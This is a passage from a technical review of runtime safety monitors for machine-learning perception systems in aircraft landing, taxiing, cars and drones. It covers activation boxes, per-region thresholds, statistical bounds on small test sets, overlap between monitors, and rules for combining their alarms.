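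Most missed objects are harmless, so the team repeated the test for misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. Only about 0.5% of the images, roughly a dozen, contained such a miss. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. A neural network trained on the same conditions caught about 85%, but it also rejected 77% of the other images, so it did little better than rejecting images at random.

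These comparisons are rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor tested on the same images, yet for missed objects the published sums range from 0.396 to 0.475. The study's more convincing result is its readable description of where the detector fails. But the specification describes each excluded cloud by the values of a single prototype and doesn't state how far the exclusion extends, an uncertainty Salvi and colleagues acknowledge. The weather and scene labels also came with the data set, whereas a car on the road would have to get them from a weather service or another perception model.

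The survey called for local monitors, meaning separate monitors for separate regions. The study did only part of this, because it learned regions but used them to exclude conditions and to provide input to one monitor. The components that He and Schumann assigned to regions were networks, not monitors. Neither study compared a set of local monitors with one general monitor on the same images.

### The predicted class and the activations

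Some monitors of a network's activations already divide responsibility by region, although their designers seldom describe them that way. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a method for image classifiers that uses the predicted class to choose a set of regions and the activations to check whether the image falls in one of them. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on labelled images, usually its training images, and record the activations of a layer close to the output. Keep only the records of images that the network classified correctly.
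2. Sort the records by class.
3. Within each class, group similar records into clusters, adding clusters until one more brings little improvement.
4. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box that contains it, by noting the lowest and highest value of each neuron.
5. In operation, look up the boxes for the class that the network predicts, and raise an alarm if the new activations lie outside all of them.

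Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with only two neurons, so that each record is a point in a plane. Four images that the network correctly assigned to class 1 gave the points (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). The first two points form one cluster and the last two another. Their boxes are

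$$G_1 = [0.078,\, 0.222] \times [0.062,\, 0.162], \qquad G_2 = [0.69,\, 0.79] \times [0.61,\, 0.71]$$

The monitor accepts a new image that the network assigns to class 1 with activations (0.14, 0.13), because these activations lie in $G_1$. It rejects an image with activations (0.58, 0.56), which lie in neither box.

Wu and colleagues added boxes for known mistakes. Two images of class 2 that the network had wrongly assigned to class 1 gave the points (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), and therefore the box

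$$B = [0.289,\, 0.389] \times [0.281,\, 0.381]$$

The monitor accepts activations that lie only in a box of correct predictions, returns "uncertain" for those that lie in both a box of correct predictions and a box of incorrect ones, and rejects all others.

The boxes in this example do not overlap, so the verdict "uncertain" never occurs. It would occur if we skipped the clustering and drew a single box around all four correct points, because that box, $[0.078, 0.79] \times [0.062, 0.71]$, contains all of $B$. The table compares the two designs. Its last two points are invented for this comparison.

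| Activations of the new image | With clustering ($G_1$, $G_2$ and $B$) | Without clustering (one large box and $B$) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.58, 0.56) | reject | accept |
| (0.35, 0.30) | reject | uncertain |
| (0.90, 0.20) | reject | reject |

The large box is mostly empty space, and it leads the monitor to accept an image unlike any that the network has classified correctly.

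Wu and colleagues use the uncertain verdict mainly to improve the design. If it is frequent, either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate right from wrong answers at that layer. Smaller clusters fix only the first problem and can hide the second, because a box around a single record will hardly ever overlap with another but is useless as a monitor. In operation, an uncertain verdict means that the network has given both right and wrong answers with similar activations. The system can't treat this verdict as an acceptance, so it needs a second monitor for such images or an alarm.

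Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on a network for handwritten digits, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. The monitors rarely rejected a digit that the network had recognised, but those with coarse boxes accepted many of the pictures of clothing used as unfamiliar inputs. The best setting differed from class to class, which supports tuning regions separately.

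Choosing the monitor by predicted class can select the wrong monitor, because the model's prediction may be wrong. Suppose a car's monitor applies a strict threshold to pedestrians and a lenient one to signposts. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, the system applies the lenient threshold. Boxes are less affected, because the monitor compares the pedestrian's activations with those of real signposts and may detect the difference. Like other checks on reported detections, they don't help if the detector misses the pedestrian altogether. The runway detector detects only one class, so dividing by class leaves a single region.

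Activations can also mislead. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a new kind of object may produce activations inside a familiar box, and they suggest running another kind of detector in parallel to catch it. Heavy noise or an attack may also move the activations from one cluster to another, so that the disturbance determines which region the input is assigned to. Retraining the network changes the activations for the same image, so engineers have to build and test the boxes again.

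### States in which an error would be dangerous

All these divisions are based on how likely an error is. One can instead divide the input space by the consequences of an error, and keep the strictest monitoring for situations in which a mistake would do harm.

Ferreira and colleagues describe two lines of research that could support assigning monitors to regions of the input space, though neither was about monitors. Dreossi and colleagues looked for system states in which a failure of the machine-learning model breaks a formal safety requirement. In their autonomous vehicle example, errors in obstacle detection were a threat only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles. Salay and colleagues adapted failure mode and effects analysis to image classifiers. In this established method, engineers list the ways a part can fail and rate the consequences. The adapted version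 examines which confusions between classes lead to a dangerous action. For example, mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not affect how a car drives, while overlooking a pedestrian may be fatal.

A simple calculation shows how such a region might look. A car that travels at speed $v$, reacts after a time $t$ and brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 53 metres. Overlooking a stopped car 200 metres ahead is harmless if the detector finds it soon afterwards, but at 60 metres there is almost no time left. Salvi and colleagues took such timing into account for their stopped car. The system loses track of the car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more lead to a crash.

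The danger region covers far fewer cases than the full set of errors. In the study's data, the detector missed an object on about 41% of images but made a hazardous error on only 0.5%. A monitor that intervened only for hazardous errors could in principle reduce availability very little.

However, the system has to detect when it is in a dangerous state. It can measure its own speed reliably, but the distance to the car ahead may come from the same detector that the monitor is supposed to check. If the detector misses the car, the road appears empty, and the system assigns its state to the harmless region just when the error matters most. The system must therefore use a separate source, such as radar, to determine the region. A landing aircraft can do this more easily because satellite navigation can supply its distance to the runway without the camera.

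### What a small region costs in evidence

However engineers draw the regions, each one needs its own test data. Suppose that a region contains 60 test images on which the detector is right, and that the monitor raises no alarm on any of them. The observed false-alarm rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is

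$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 images this gives 4.9%, so the test supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the monitor falsely rejects at most about one good image in 20.

| Test images, none with a false alarm | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is reasonably large, so halving the number of images in a region roughly doubles the bound. With 600 clean images in a single region, the bound is 0.5%. Splitting them evenly over ten regions raises it to 4.9% in each. Each of the ten bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so an engineer who wants 95% confidence in all of them together has to replace 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula, which raises each bound to 8.5%.

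Real images are seldom independent, which makes the problem worse. The runway study's test set averages 28 images per runway. If a monitor performs poorly on one runway, it probably does so on most images of it, so 60 images of two runways provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

Missed errors are even harder to bound than false alarms, because only images on which the detector is wrong count towards $n$. If the detector is wrong on 20% of the images in a region, it takes about 300 images to collect 60 errors. The same formula gives an upper limit on the catch rate when a monitor catches nothing. The fuzzy monitor caught none of a dozen hazardous misses, but its true catch rate could still have been as high as about one in five.

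Salvi and colleagues do allow for small samples. To the error rate $\gamma$ that they observe among the $n$ images in a region, they add a margin

$$\Delta = v\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}$$

where $v$ depends on the desired confidence. The margin shrinks as the region fills up, as it should. But if the observed rate is zero, the margin is zero too, even for a region with three images. The bound above doesn't have this defect, and engineers should use it, or another exact method, wherever a region shows no errors.

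Boxes raise the same problem. The digit network that Wu and colleagues monitored was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, which leaves only about 144 mistakes, or about 14 per class, for building the error boxes. The boxes of correct predictions have another problem. By construction, the monitor accepts every image used to build them, so those images can't be used to measure its false-alarm rate. When Henzinger and colleagues monitored a traffic-sign network, the boxes were too tight for new images because there were fewer than 1,000 training images per class. They used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%, which gave up some precision.

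Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose to attach a statistical guarantee to each box. From the known points inside a box $b$, engineers would derive a statement of the form

$$P(\text{err}_b \leq \varepsilon_b) > 1 - \delta_b$$

meaning that the error rate in the box is at most $\varepsilon_b$, with confidence of more than $1 - \delta_b$. A second statement would limit how often a future image falls outside the boxes that have such a guarantee. Uncertain boxes get none. Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of the two statements to future work, and they report no experiment. Their proposal does make the trade-off explicit, since smaller boxes describe the activations more closely but hold fewer points to support a guarantee.

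### What a single threshold can hide

With so little data per region, it is tempting to set one threshold for all images. The overall false-alarm rate is then easy to measure, but it is an average. If region $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the images that the detector gets right, and the monitor falsely rejects a share $\alpha_k$ of them, the overall rate is

$$\alpha = \sum_k w_k\,\alpha_k$$

Suppose the runway detector is right on 10,000 images, 100 of which show a runway at dusk with the sun low behind it. An overall false-alarm rate of 2% means 200 false alarms. If 50 of them fell on the dusk images and 150 on the other 9,900, the monitor would reject half of the dusk images and about 1.5% of the rest. An airline that always lands at dusk would find the system nearly unusable, although the test report gives a rate of 2%. Conformal p-values, which rank a new image's score among the scores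 of known good images, also limit false alarms only on average if engineers pool the images from all regions.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each region using that region's images. For the dusk images, however, a 2% target means choosing the threshold that rejects two images out of 100, and another hundred images might have given a different threshold. It is therefore sensible to give a region its own threshold only where the test data show that it differs clearly from the rest, or where the safety analysis gives a reason to expect a difference.

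A new threshold also can't add information the monitor lacks. In severe fog, the input monitor in the runway study hardly distinguished the detector's errors from its correct answers. A more lenient threshold for fog would let through more of the images the detector gets right, but probably also nearly as many of those it gets wrong, so that region needs a different monitor.

### Borders, gaps and a default monitor

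When conditions are near the border between two regions, the system can switch back and forth between them. He and Schumann guard against this with two waiting times. Their example rule switches to the second network only if the image has been fuzzy for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active within the last 20 seconds.

Waiting before switching monitors is acceptable for an aircraft taxiing slowly. On an approach at 70 metres per second, the aircraft crosses the runway detector's whole range, from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles, in about 77 seconds. A 10-second delay would leave the wrong monitor active for an eighth of that time. If one monitor is clearly stricter than the other, the system can switch to it at once and wait only before switching back. If neither is, the system can run both near the border and act on an alarm from either, which reduces availability somewhat but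 causes no delay. He and Schumann also suggest tracking the trend of the measurements, so that the system can prepare for a region before the measurements reach it.

The methods differ in whether an input can belong to no region. Boxes leave most of the activation space unassigned, and the monitor rejects any input that falls there. In the fuzzy method, the degree of membership never reaches zero, so even conditions absent from the training data belong slightly to every cloud. A sandstorm, for example, would still have a closest prototype, and the formula would not mark it as new. A minimum degree of membership would leave such inputs visibly unassigned.

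If regions have numerical limits, engineers can formally check them for gaps and overlaps before the system goes into service. They still need a rule for images with no assigned monitor, because a sensor may fail and leave the region unknown. One option is a default monitor with a threshold set on images from all regions. It would have to work where engineers have the least evidence about the detector, so its threshold should be at least as strict as those of the surrounding regions. Another option is to reject every unassigned image. This adds nothing to the residual hazard, and its availability cost cannot exceed the share of images that are unassigned. If that share is 2%, the availability cost is at most 0.02. He and Schumann chose a similar rule for their taxiing aircraft. When none of the networks meets the requirements, the system hands control to a fallback component that engineers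 have assured by conventional means.

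## Measuring what each monitor adds

After engineers assign monitors to threats or regions, they still have to find out whether each monitor is worth keeping. Two monitors may catch the same errors, and a third may add little except false alarms. Engineers can't find this out by testing each monitor alone.

### Running every monitor on every image

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 uncorrupted test images in the runway study. Used alone, the operational design domain (ODD) monitor had a safety gain of 0.046, the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor 0.041 and the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor 0.040. Together, the three would have had a safety gain of 0.046 if they had caught as many of the same errors as possible, and 0.127 if they had never caught the same error. The separate test results are consistent with any combined gain in that range.

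To measure what each monitor adds, engineers collect paired data by running every monitor on every test image and recording all the verdicts, along with whether the detector was right. When monitors run in series, the last one never processes an image that an earlier one has rejected, so a log from normal service would lack those verdicts. During the test, each monitor must therefore process every image, including those that another monitor has rejected.

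Dario and colleagues measured what each monitor adds and published the results for every combination of their monitors. A combination rejects an image if at least one of its monitors does.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
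| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The study doesn't list the overlaps, but they follow from these figures by inclusion and exclusion. Let $S_A$ be the safety gain of monitor $A$ alone and $S_{AB}$ that of $A$ and $B$ together. The sum $S_A + S_B$ counts the errors that both monitors caught twice, so the share they both caught is

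$$O_{AB} = S_A + S_B - S_{AB}$$

For the ODD and OOD monitors this gives 0.046 + 0.041 − 0.074 = 0.013. The overlap is 0.012 for ODD and OMS, and 0.010 for OOD and OMS. The share that all three caught is

$$O_{ABC} = S_{ABC} - (S_A + S_B + S_C) + (O_{AB} + O_{AC} + O_{BC})$$

which comes to 0.097 − 0.127 + 0.035 = 0.005. The errors that only $A$ caught are those the full set loses when $A$ is removed, or $S_{ABC} - S_{BC}$. For the ODD monitor that is 0.097 − 0.071 = 0.026. The same arithmetic applied to the availability costs sorts the false alarms.

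| Monitors that raised an alarm | Detector wrong | Detector right |
|---|---|---|
| ODD only | 0.026 | 0.109 |
| OOD only | 0.023 | 0.108 |
| OMS only | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| ODD and OOD only | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| ODD and OMS only | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| OOD and OMS only | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| All three | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| None | 0.105 | 0.487 |

Exactly one monitor caught the error on 7.2% of all images, exactly two on 2.0%, and all three on 0.5%. So about three quarters of the errors the system stopped were caught by only one monitor, and removing any of the three would let some of them through. False alarms overlapped even less. Exactly one monitor raised a false alarm on 25.3% of images, exactly two on 5.2%, and all three on 0.6%. One can also use these rows to calculate how a voting rule would have performed.

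The smallest figures are the least reliable. Dario and colleagues rounded their results to three decimals, and the estimate for errors caught by all three monitors combines seven rounded numbers. The true value could be anywhere between 0.0015 and 0.0085, or roughly 3 to 19 images. The rows for a single monitor combine only two rounded numbers and are off by 0.001 at most.

Chance is a larger source of doubt. Each monitor caught between 50 and 60 errors that the others missed, and a few awkward runways could account for much of the count in any one row. Engineers with the raw data can check this by drawing 79 runways at random with replacement, recalculating the table, and repeating the process a few thousand times. They should draw whole runways rather than individual images, since images of the same runway are not independent.

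### The price of one more monitor

Adding a monitor to a set that rejects on any alarm can never lower the safety gain, so the useful question is what the extra errors cost. For a monitor added last, the price is

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{false alarms that only this monitor raises}}{\text{errors that only this monitor catches}}$$

| Monitor added last | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra error | Same ratio for random rejection |
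|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.026 | 0.109 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| OOD | 0.023 | 0.108 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| OMS | 0.023 | 0.036 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The last column gives the number of false alarms per error caught for a monitor that rejects images at random. Without the OOD monitor, the other two accept images on which the detector is wrong (12.7% of all images) and images on which it is right (59.5% of all images), so rejecting accepted images at random would raise 4.7 false alarms per error caught. The OOD monitor raised just as many per extra error, so on uncorrupted images its additional alarms carried practically no information about where the detector was wrong. The OMS monitor caught as many extra errors with a third of the false alarms, and the rounding in the published figures is too small to change that ranking.

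Removing the OOD monitor on these grounds would be a mistake, because it is meant to catch damaged and degraded images, and this test set contains few or none. The operator accepts the monitor's drawbacks on ordinary images on every flight in exchange for protection on the rare flight with a failing camera. Deciding whether that tradeoff is worthwhile requires an estimate of how often cameras fail, which no test set can provide.

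The justification for the ODD monitor is different because the specification requires it to reject images outside the approach cone, whether or not the detector is right about them. About a fifth of the test images lie outside the cone. The detector was wrong barely more often on those images (22%) than on the images inside the cone (20%), so rejecting them does little to separate this detector's errors from its correct answers.

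How much a monitor adds depends on which monitors are already in place. In the order that images pass through them, the ODD monitor contributes 0.046, the OOD monitor 0.028 and the OMS monitor 0.023. In the reverse order, the OMS monitor contributes 0.040, the OOD monitor 0.031 and the ODD monitor 0.026. The total is 0.097 both times, but the first monitor's figure includes all the errors it catches that other monitors would also catch. Dario and colleagues chart only the first order, which gives the ODD monitor the larger of its two figures. The relevant figure for deciding whether to keep a monitor is its contribution when added last.

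Prices also depend heavily on how good the detector is. If a monitor alone catches a share $c$ of the detector's errors and alone rejects a share $a$ of its correct answers, then at an error rate $e$

$$\text{price} = \frac{a\,(1-e)}{c\,e}$$

For the OMS monitor, $c$ is 0.114 and $a$ is 0.045, so at the detector's error rate of 20.2% it raises 1.6 false alarms for each extra error it catches. A detector fit for a landing system would have to be wrong far less often. At an error rate of 1%, with $a$ and $c$ unchanged, the OMS monitor would raise 39 false alarms for each extra error it caught, and the OOD monitor about 118. The low numbers of false alarms per extra error in the table are partly due to the detector's high error rate.

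### Nearly additive, or nearly independent?

Dario and colleagues write that the combined gain nearly matches the sum of the individual gains, and take this as evidence that their three kinds of monitor complement each other. The combined gain is 0.097, or 76% of the 0.127 sum, so "nearly" is generous. But the sum is a demanding standard, because monitors reach it only if they never catch the same error, and even independent monitors will sometimes catch the same error by chance.

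Independence makes a fairer comparison. Used alone, the ODD monitor missed 77.2% of the errors, the OOD monitor 79.7% and the OMS monitor 80.2%. If a miss by one made a miss by another neither more nor less likely, all three would miss

$$0.772 \times 0.797 \times 0.802 = 0.494$$

of the errors. Multiplied by the error rate of 0.202, this predicts a residual hazard of 0.100, while the observed value is 0.105. The difference is about 12 images. Independent monitors would have achieved 81% of the sum, so most of the shortfall from perfect addition is what chance alone would produce. The remainder has the sign one would expect if the monitors had a slight tendency to miss the same images, but a single runway could supply 12 images.

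The false alarms also overlap a little more than they would by chance, and here the overlap helps, because the operator loses only one image when two monitors wrongly reject the same one. The observed availability cost was 0.311, and it would have been 0.322 if the false alarms had been independent.

These figures are averages over one set of images, and the overlap between monitors depends on the images used. Adding the OMS monitor to the OOD monitor raised the safety gain by 0.030 on uncorrupted images, 0.052 in medium frosted blur, and 0.003 in severe fog. It added nothing in severe noise, because the OOD monitor had already rejected every image. A designer who looked only at the foggy and noisy images would remove the OMS monitor, which has the smallest drawback in clear weather.

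Every monitor can also be weak in the same condition, even when their misses are close to independent on average. In medium frosted blur, the OOD and OMS monitors together missed 71% of the detector's errors. Engineers who multiply two miss rates from ordinary images and apply the result to blurred ones will greatly overestimate the protection.

### Inputs that are hard for every monitor

Two monitors built independently by separate teams may still fail together, because some errors are hard for any monitor to detect. For example, the detector might draw its rectangle around a taxiway that looks just like a runway. If the image is sharp, its brightness is normal, the aircraft is inside the approach cone, and the activations resemble those of a correct detection, there is no sign of the error for any of the three monitors to detect.

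Reliability theory expresses this by giving each input a difficulty. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a monitor, picked at random from all those a team might have built, misses the detector's error on input $x$. Two teams that use the same methods but work separately will both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all errors, the probability that both miss is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

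The first term is the rate at which both monitors would miss an error if their misses were independent. The variance can't be negative, so both miss at least that often, and more often whenever errors differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the errors have a difficulty of 0.6 and the other half have a difficulty of 1, which means no monitor of this kind will ever find them. Each monitor misses 80% of errors on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 64%. Both actually miss 68%, the average of 36% for the first half and 100% for the second.

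Monitors that use different methods can have different difficulties, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The probability that both miss becomes

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

and the covariance may be negative. If the half of the errors that is hopeless for $A$ has a difficulty of 0.6 for $B$, and the other way round, then both monitors miss only 60%, which is better than independence. This is the formal argument for combining monitors that use different kinds of evidence, such as flight data, image statistics and activations. Adding a second monitor of the same kind can reduce the variance between designs but leaves the hopeless half untouched.

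In the corrupted runway images, for example, the OOD monitor missed none of the errors in severe noise and 85% of those in medium frosted blur, or 42% on average if each condition contributes the same number of errors. The OMS monitor missed 94% and 84%, or 89% on average. If the monitors' misses were independent, 38% of the errors would get past both monitors, and the actual figure is 36%. The gain is small because the OMS monitor missed most errors in both conditions.

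For the uncorrupted images, the covariances are slightly positive for all three pairs of monitors. Using a different kind of evidence for each monitor brought the runway system's monitors close to independence but did not make the covariances negative. An attacker can search for inputs that all the monitors miss, so independence on natural faults gives no assurance against attacks.

### A better model can make its monitor worse

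The measured overlap between monitors depends on both the monitors and the model they watch. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how well an unchanged monitor works after engineers improve the model. Their model was a neural network that drove a simulated car, turning sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. The monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked obstacles ahead with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close.

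The team saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They applied paired testing to whole drives. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm would have slowed the car, and it might never have met the hazard.

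They call the share of crashes that the monitor prevented its coverage. The crash rate of the complete car is then

$$\text{crash rate with monitor} = \text{crash rate without monitor} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

The results show why measuring the two factors separately fails. Separate estimates take much less testing than counting the rare crashes of the complete system, and they would let developers retrain the network as often as they liked and update only the first factor.

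| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | second | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Default | fifth | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | second | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

The fifth version of the network was much safer than the second on its own, but with the monitor it crashed more often than the second did, by 18% when there were twice as many vehicles. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and more of the hazards it still caused were ones the monitor couldn't stop. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the car with the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An estimate based on the coverage measured with the second version would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

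The car in this experiment drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that their numbers carry over to real vehicles. They present the result as proof that the effect exists, so anyone arguing that a system is safe can't assume it away. The experiment was also designed so that the monitor's false alarms could not cause accidents, such as a collision from behind after hard braking. The monitor responded to the car's behaviour, whereas most monitors in this field check a perception model, but the same reasoning applies to both.

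Suppose that retraining the runway detector removed exactly the errors that the three monitors now catch, and changed nothing else. The detector's error rate would fall from 20.2% to 10.5%. The residual hazard would stay at 0.105, the safety gain would drop to zero, and every alarm would be false. The effect of a real retraining would be less extreme, but engineers can only measure it by repeating the paired test with all the monitors after each change to the detector.

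### Several monitors in a complete system

All the runway figures count single images. A few teams have instead put several monitors into a complete system and observed what it did.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes an architecture that Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and the estimate guides the steering. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. The first uses satellite navigation and is the preferred source. The second uses classical image processing to locate the painted line, and takes over if the satellite signal is lost or has the larger error. The third is used when both are unavailable, and adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, starting from the last best estimate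 that either of the others supplied. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume after an intervention.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. Another component commands normal speed, slow or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, which avoids needless stops on the runway.

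To provoke failures, Ferreira and colleagues trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and tested taxiing an aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. They report that the monitored system kept the aircraft on the runway in every case in their experiments where the network would have taken it off.

If there were only 20 such cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The choice of fault also favoured the monitors, since the sun's position doesn't affect satellite navigation or accelerometers. The test does clearly show another reason for having several monitors, which is to keep a usable estimate available when one source drops out. The first three overlap almost completely by design because they measure the same quantity, so two of them would look superfluous if judged only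 by the extra errors they catch. Since the selector relies on one at a time, adding another doesn't add its false alarms to the total.

Other designs combine monitors that look for different faults. Ferreira and colleagues describe one by Buerkle and colleagues that has two kinds of check. The sensor check uses an autoencoder to find abnormal input images, and the plausibility check tests whether the model's predictions are coherent in space and time.

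Guerin and colleagues tested a similar but simpler pair of monitors in a simulated car with emergency braking. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the simulated car brakes if its detector reports a person in a critical zone ahead. The first monitor raises an alarm if the contrast in the image drops too low, as it does in fog. The second raises one if a detection suddenly appears in front of the car, which suggests the object isn't real. Either alarm stops the car at once. The team ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels, most at several intensities.

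Guerin and colleagues scored the same runs by frame and by outcome. In the frame-by-frame scoring, the detector was wrong 24.7% of the time, and the monitors had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065. In the scoring by outcome, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitors. The monitors prevented half of these accidents, about four out of eight, while availability fell by 80%. With so few accidents, the true share prevented could be anywhere from about 16% to 84% at 95% confidence, but the loss of availability is beyond doubt. They scored the two checks only as a pair, so we can't tell from their results which one prevented the accidents or which one stopped the car needlessly.

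The third system is a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image with a class such as road, building or tree, and the drone looks for a circular area free of dangerous pixels. Ferreira and colleagues report that its designers combined three monitors. One runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Another examines each candidate area again at full resolution, and the third uses a hierarchy of classes.

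Guerin and colleagues tested the full-resolution monitor alone on 420 images: 70 originals and five disturbed versions of each. It removed about 80% of the hazard when they counted candidate areas, but only about a third when they scored the drone's final landing place.

| System | Unit of the first count | Hazard removed | Unit of the second count | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with two checks | frame | 76% | accident | 50% |
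| Drone with one monitor | candidate area | 80% | chosen landing place | 34% |

### Why frame counts and outcomes differ

In both systems, counting single decisions overstated how well the monitors worked. Ferreira and colleagues cite another comparison with a similar result, in which simulation tests exposed several safety violations that offline tests of the model had missed.

Much of the gap comes from actions that can't be undone. In the simulated car, the first alarm ended the run. If false alarms fell at random on 6.5% of the frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, in a run of 220. A false-alarm rate that looks modest for a classifier is therefore far too high for a car that stops for good at the first alarm. Part of the harm comes from the recovery action, since the same false alarm would only slow the taxiing aircraft for a few seconds.

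A false alarm can endanger the drone, because the monitor may reject the only good landing area. If the drone finds no landing area, it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Wrong rejections that left the drone with a worse place to land therefore offset some of the benefit of the correct ones.

Errors also come in runs. A detector whose misses come in long unbroken runs is far more dangerous than one with the same error rate but scattered single misses. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a monitor that misses an error in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and a small residual hazard per frame may consist of a few long failures. Per-frame scoring also ignores timing. It counts an alarm half a second before a collision as a success, even though the car can no longer stop.

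A landing makes heavy demands on both counts. At ten images a second, an approach through the runway detector's full range of about 77 seconds produces 770 images. Suppose a single alarm is enough to abandon the landing and that the monitors falsely reject only one good image in a thousand, independently of one another. Then

$$1 - 0.999^{770} \approx 0.54$$

so more than half of all good approaches would end in a needless go-around. Real false alarms cluster, which lowers that share, but the runway study's three monitors falsely rejected 39% of the images that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues themselves consider the availability too low for use in a safety-critical system.

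Engineers can measure something closer to the outcome, without simulating whole flights, by monitoring the quantity that the aircraft uses. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that reports each runway feature it finds with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The system computes the aircraft's position from this output. A check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers compare redundant signals to find a faulty one, then tests whether the features are consistent with one another. With such a check, engineers can score an error by how far it moves the computed position. A rectangle that just fails the 70% overlap test but barely shifts the position would no longer count the same as one drawn around the wrong strip of concrete.

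## Combining alarms under a false-alarm limit

The runway system rejects an image as soon as any of its three monitors raises an alarm. This rule stopped 48% of the detector's errors, but it also rejected images that the detector had got right, which made up 31% of the total. Operators usually set a limit on false alarms in advance, and engineers then try to catch as many errors as they can within that limit. How many they catch depends partly on the combination rule, the function that turns the monitors' outputs into one decision.

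### Counting alarms

When monitors only accept or reject, most combination rules count alarms. With $n$ monitors, the system rejects an image if at least $k$ of them raise an alarm. Setting $k = 1$ gives the any-alarm rule, $k = n$ requires an alarm from every monitor, and the values in between give voting rules. Running monitors in series is equivalent to $k = 1$ if each monitor checks the images that the previous one accepted, and to $k = n$ if each checks only the images that the previous one rejected.

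Suppose that five monitors each falsely reject 1% of good images. Under the any-alarm rule, the joint rate is 1% if they all reject the same images and 5% if no two ever reject the same one. If they are independent, it is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

When any one monitor can reject an image, the false-alarm rate climbs with the number of monitors. Twenty independent monitors with a 5% false-alarm rate each would reject 64% of good images. Two papers start from this problem. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines evidence from the layers of one network, and *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) combines several networks. If each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, requiring all of them to agree before rejecting an image keeps the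 joint rate at 1% or less, but an error then gets through if even one monitor misses it.

Two-of-three voting looks like a sensible compromise. Its result for the runway system follows from the published safety gains:

$$S_{\text{vote}} = S_{AB} + S_{AC} + S_{BC} - 2\,S_{ABC}$$

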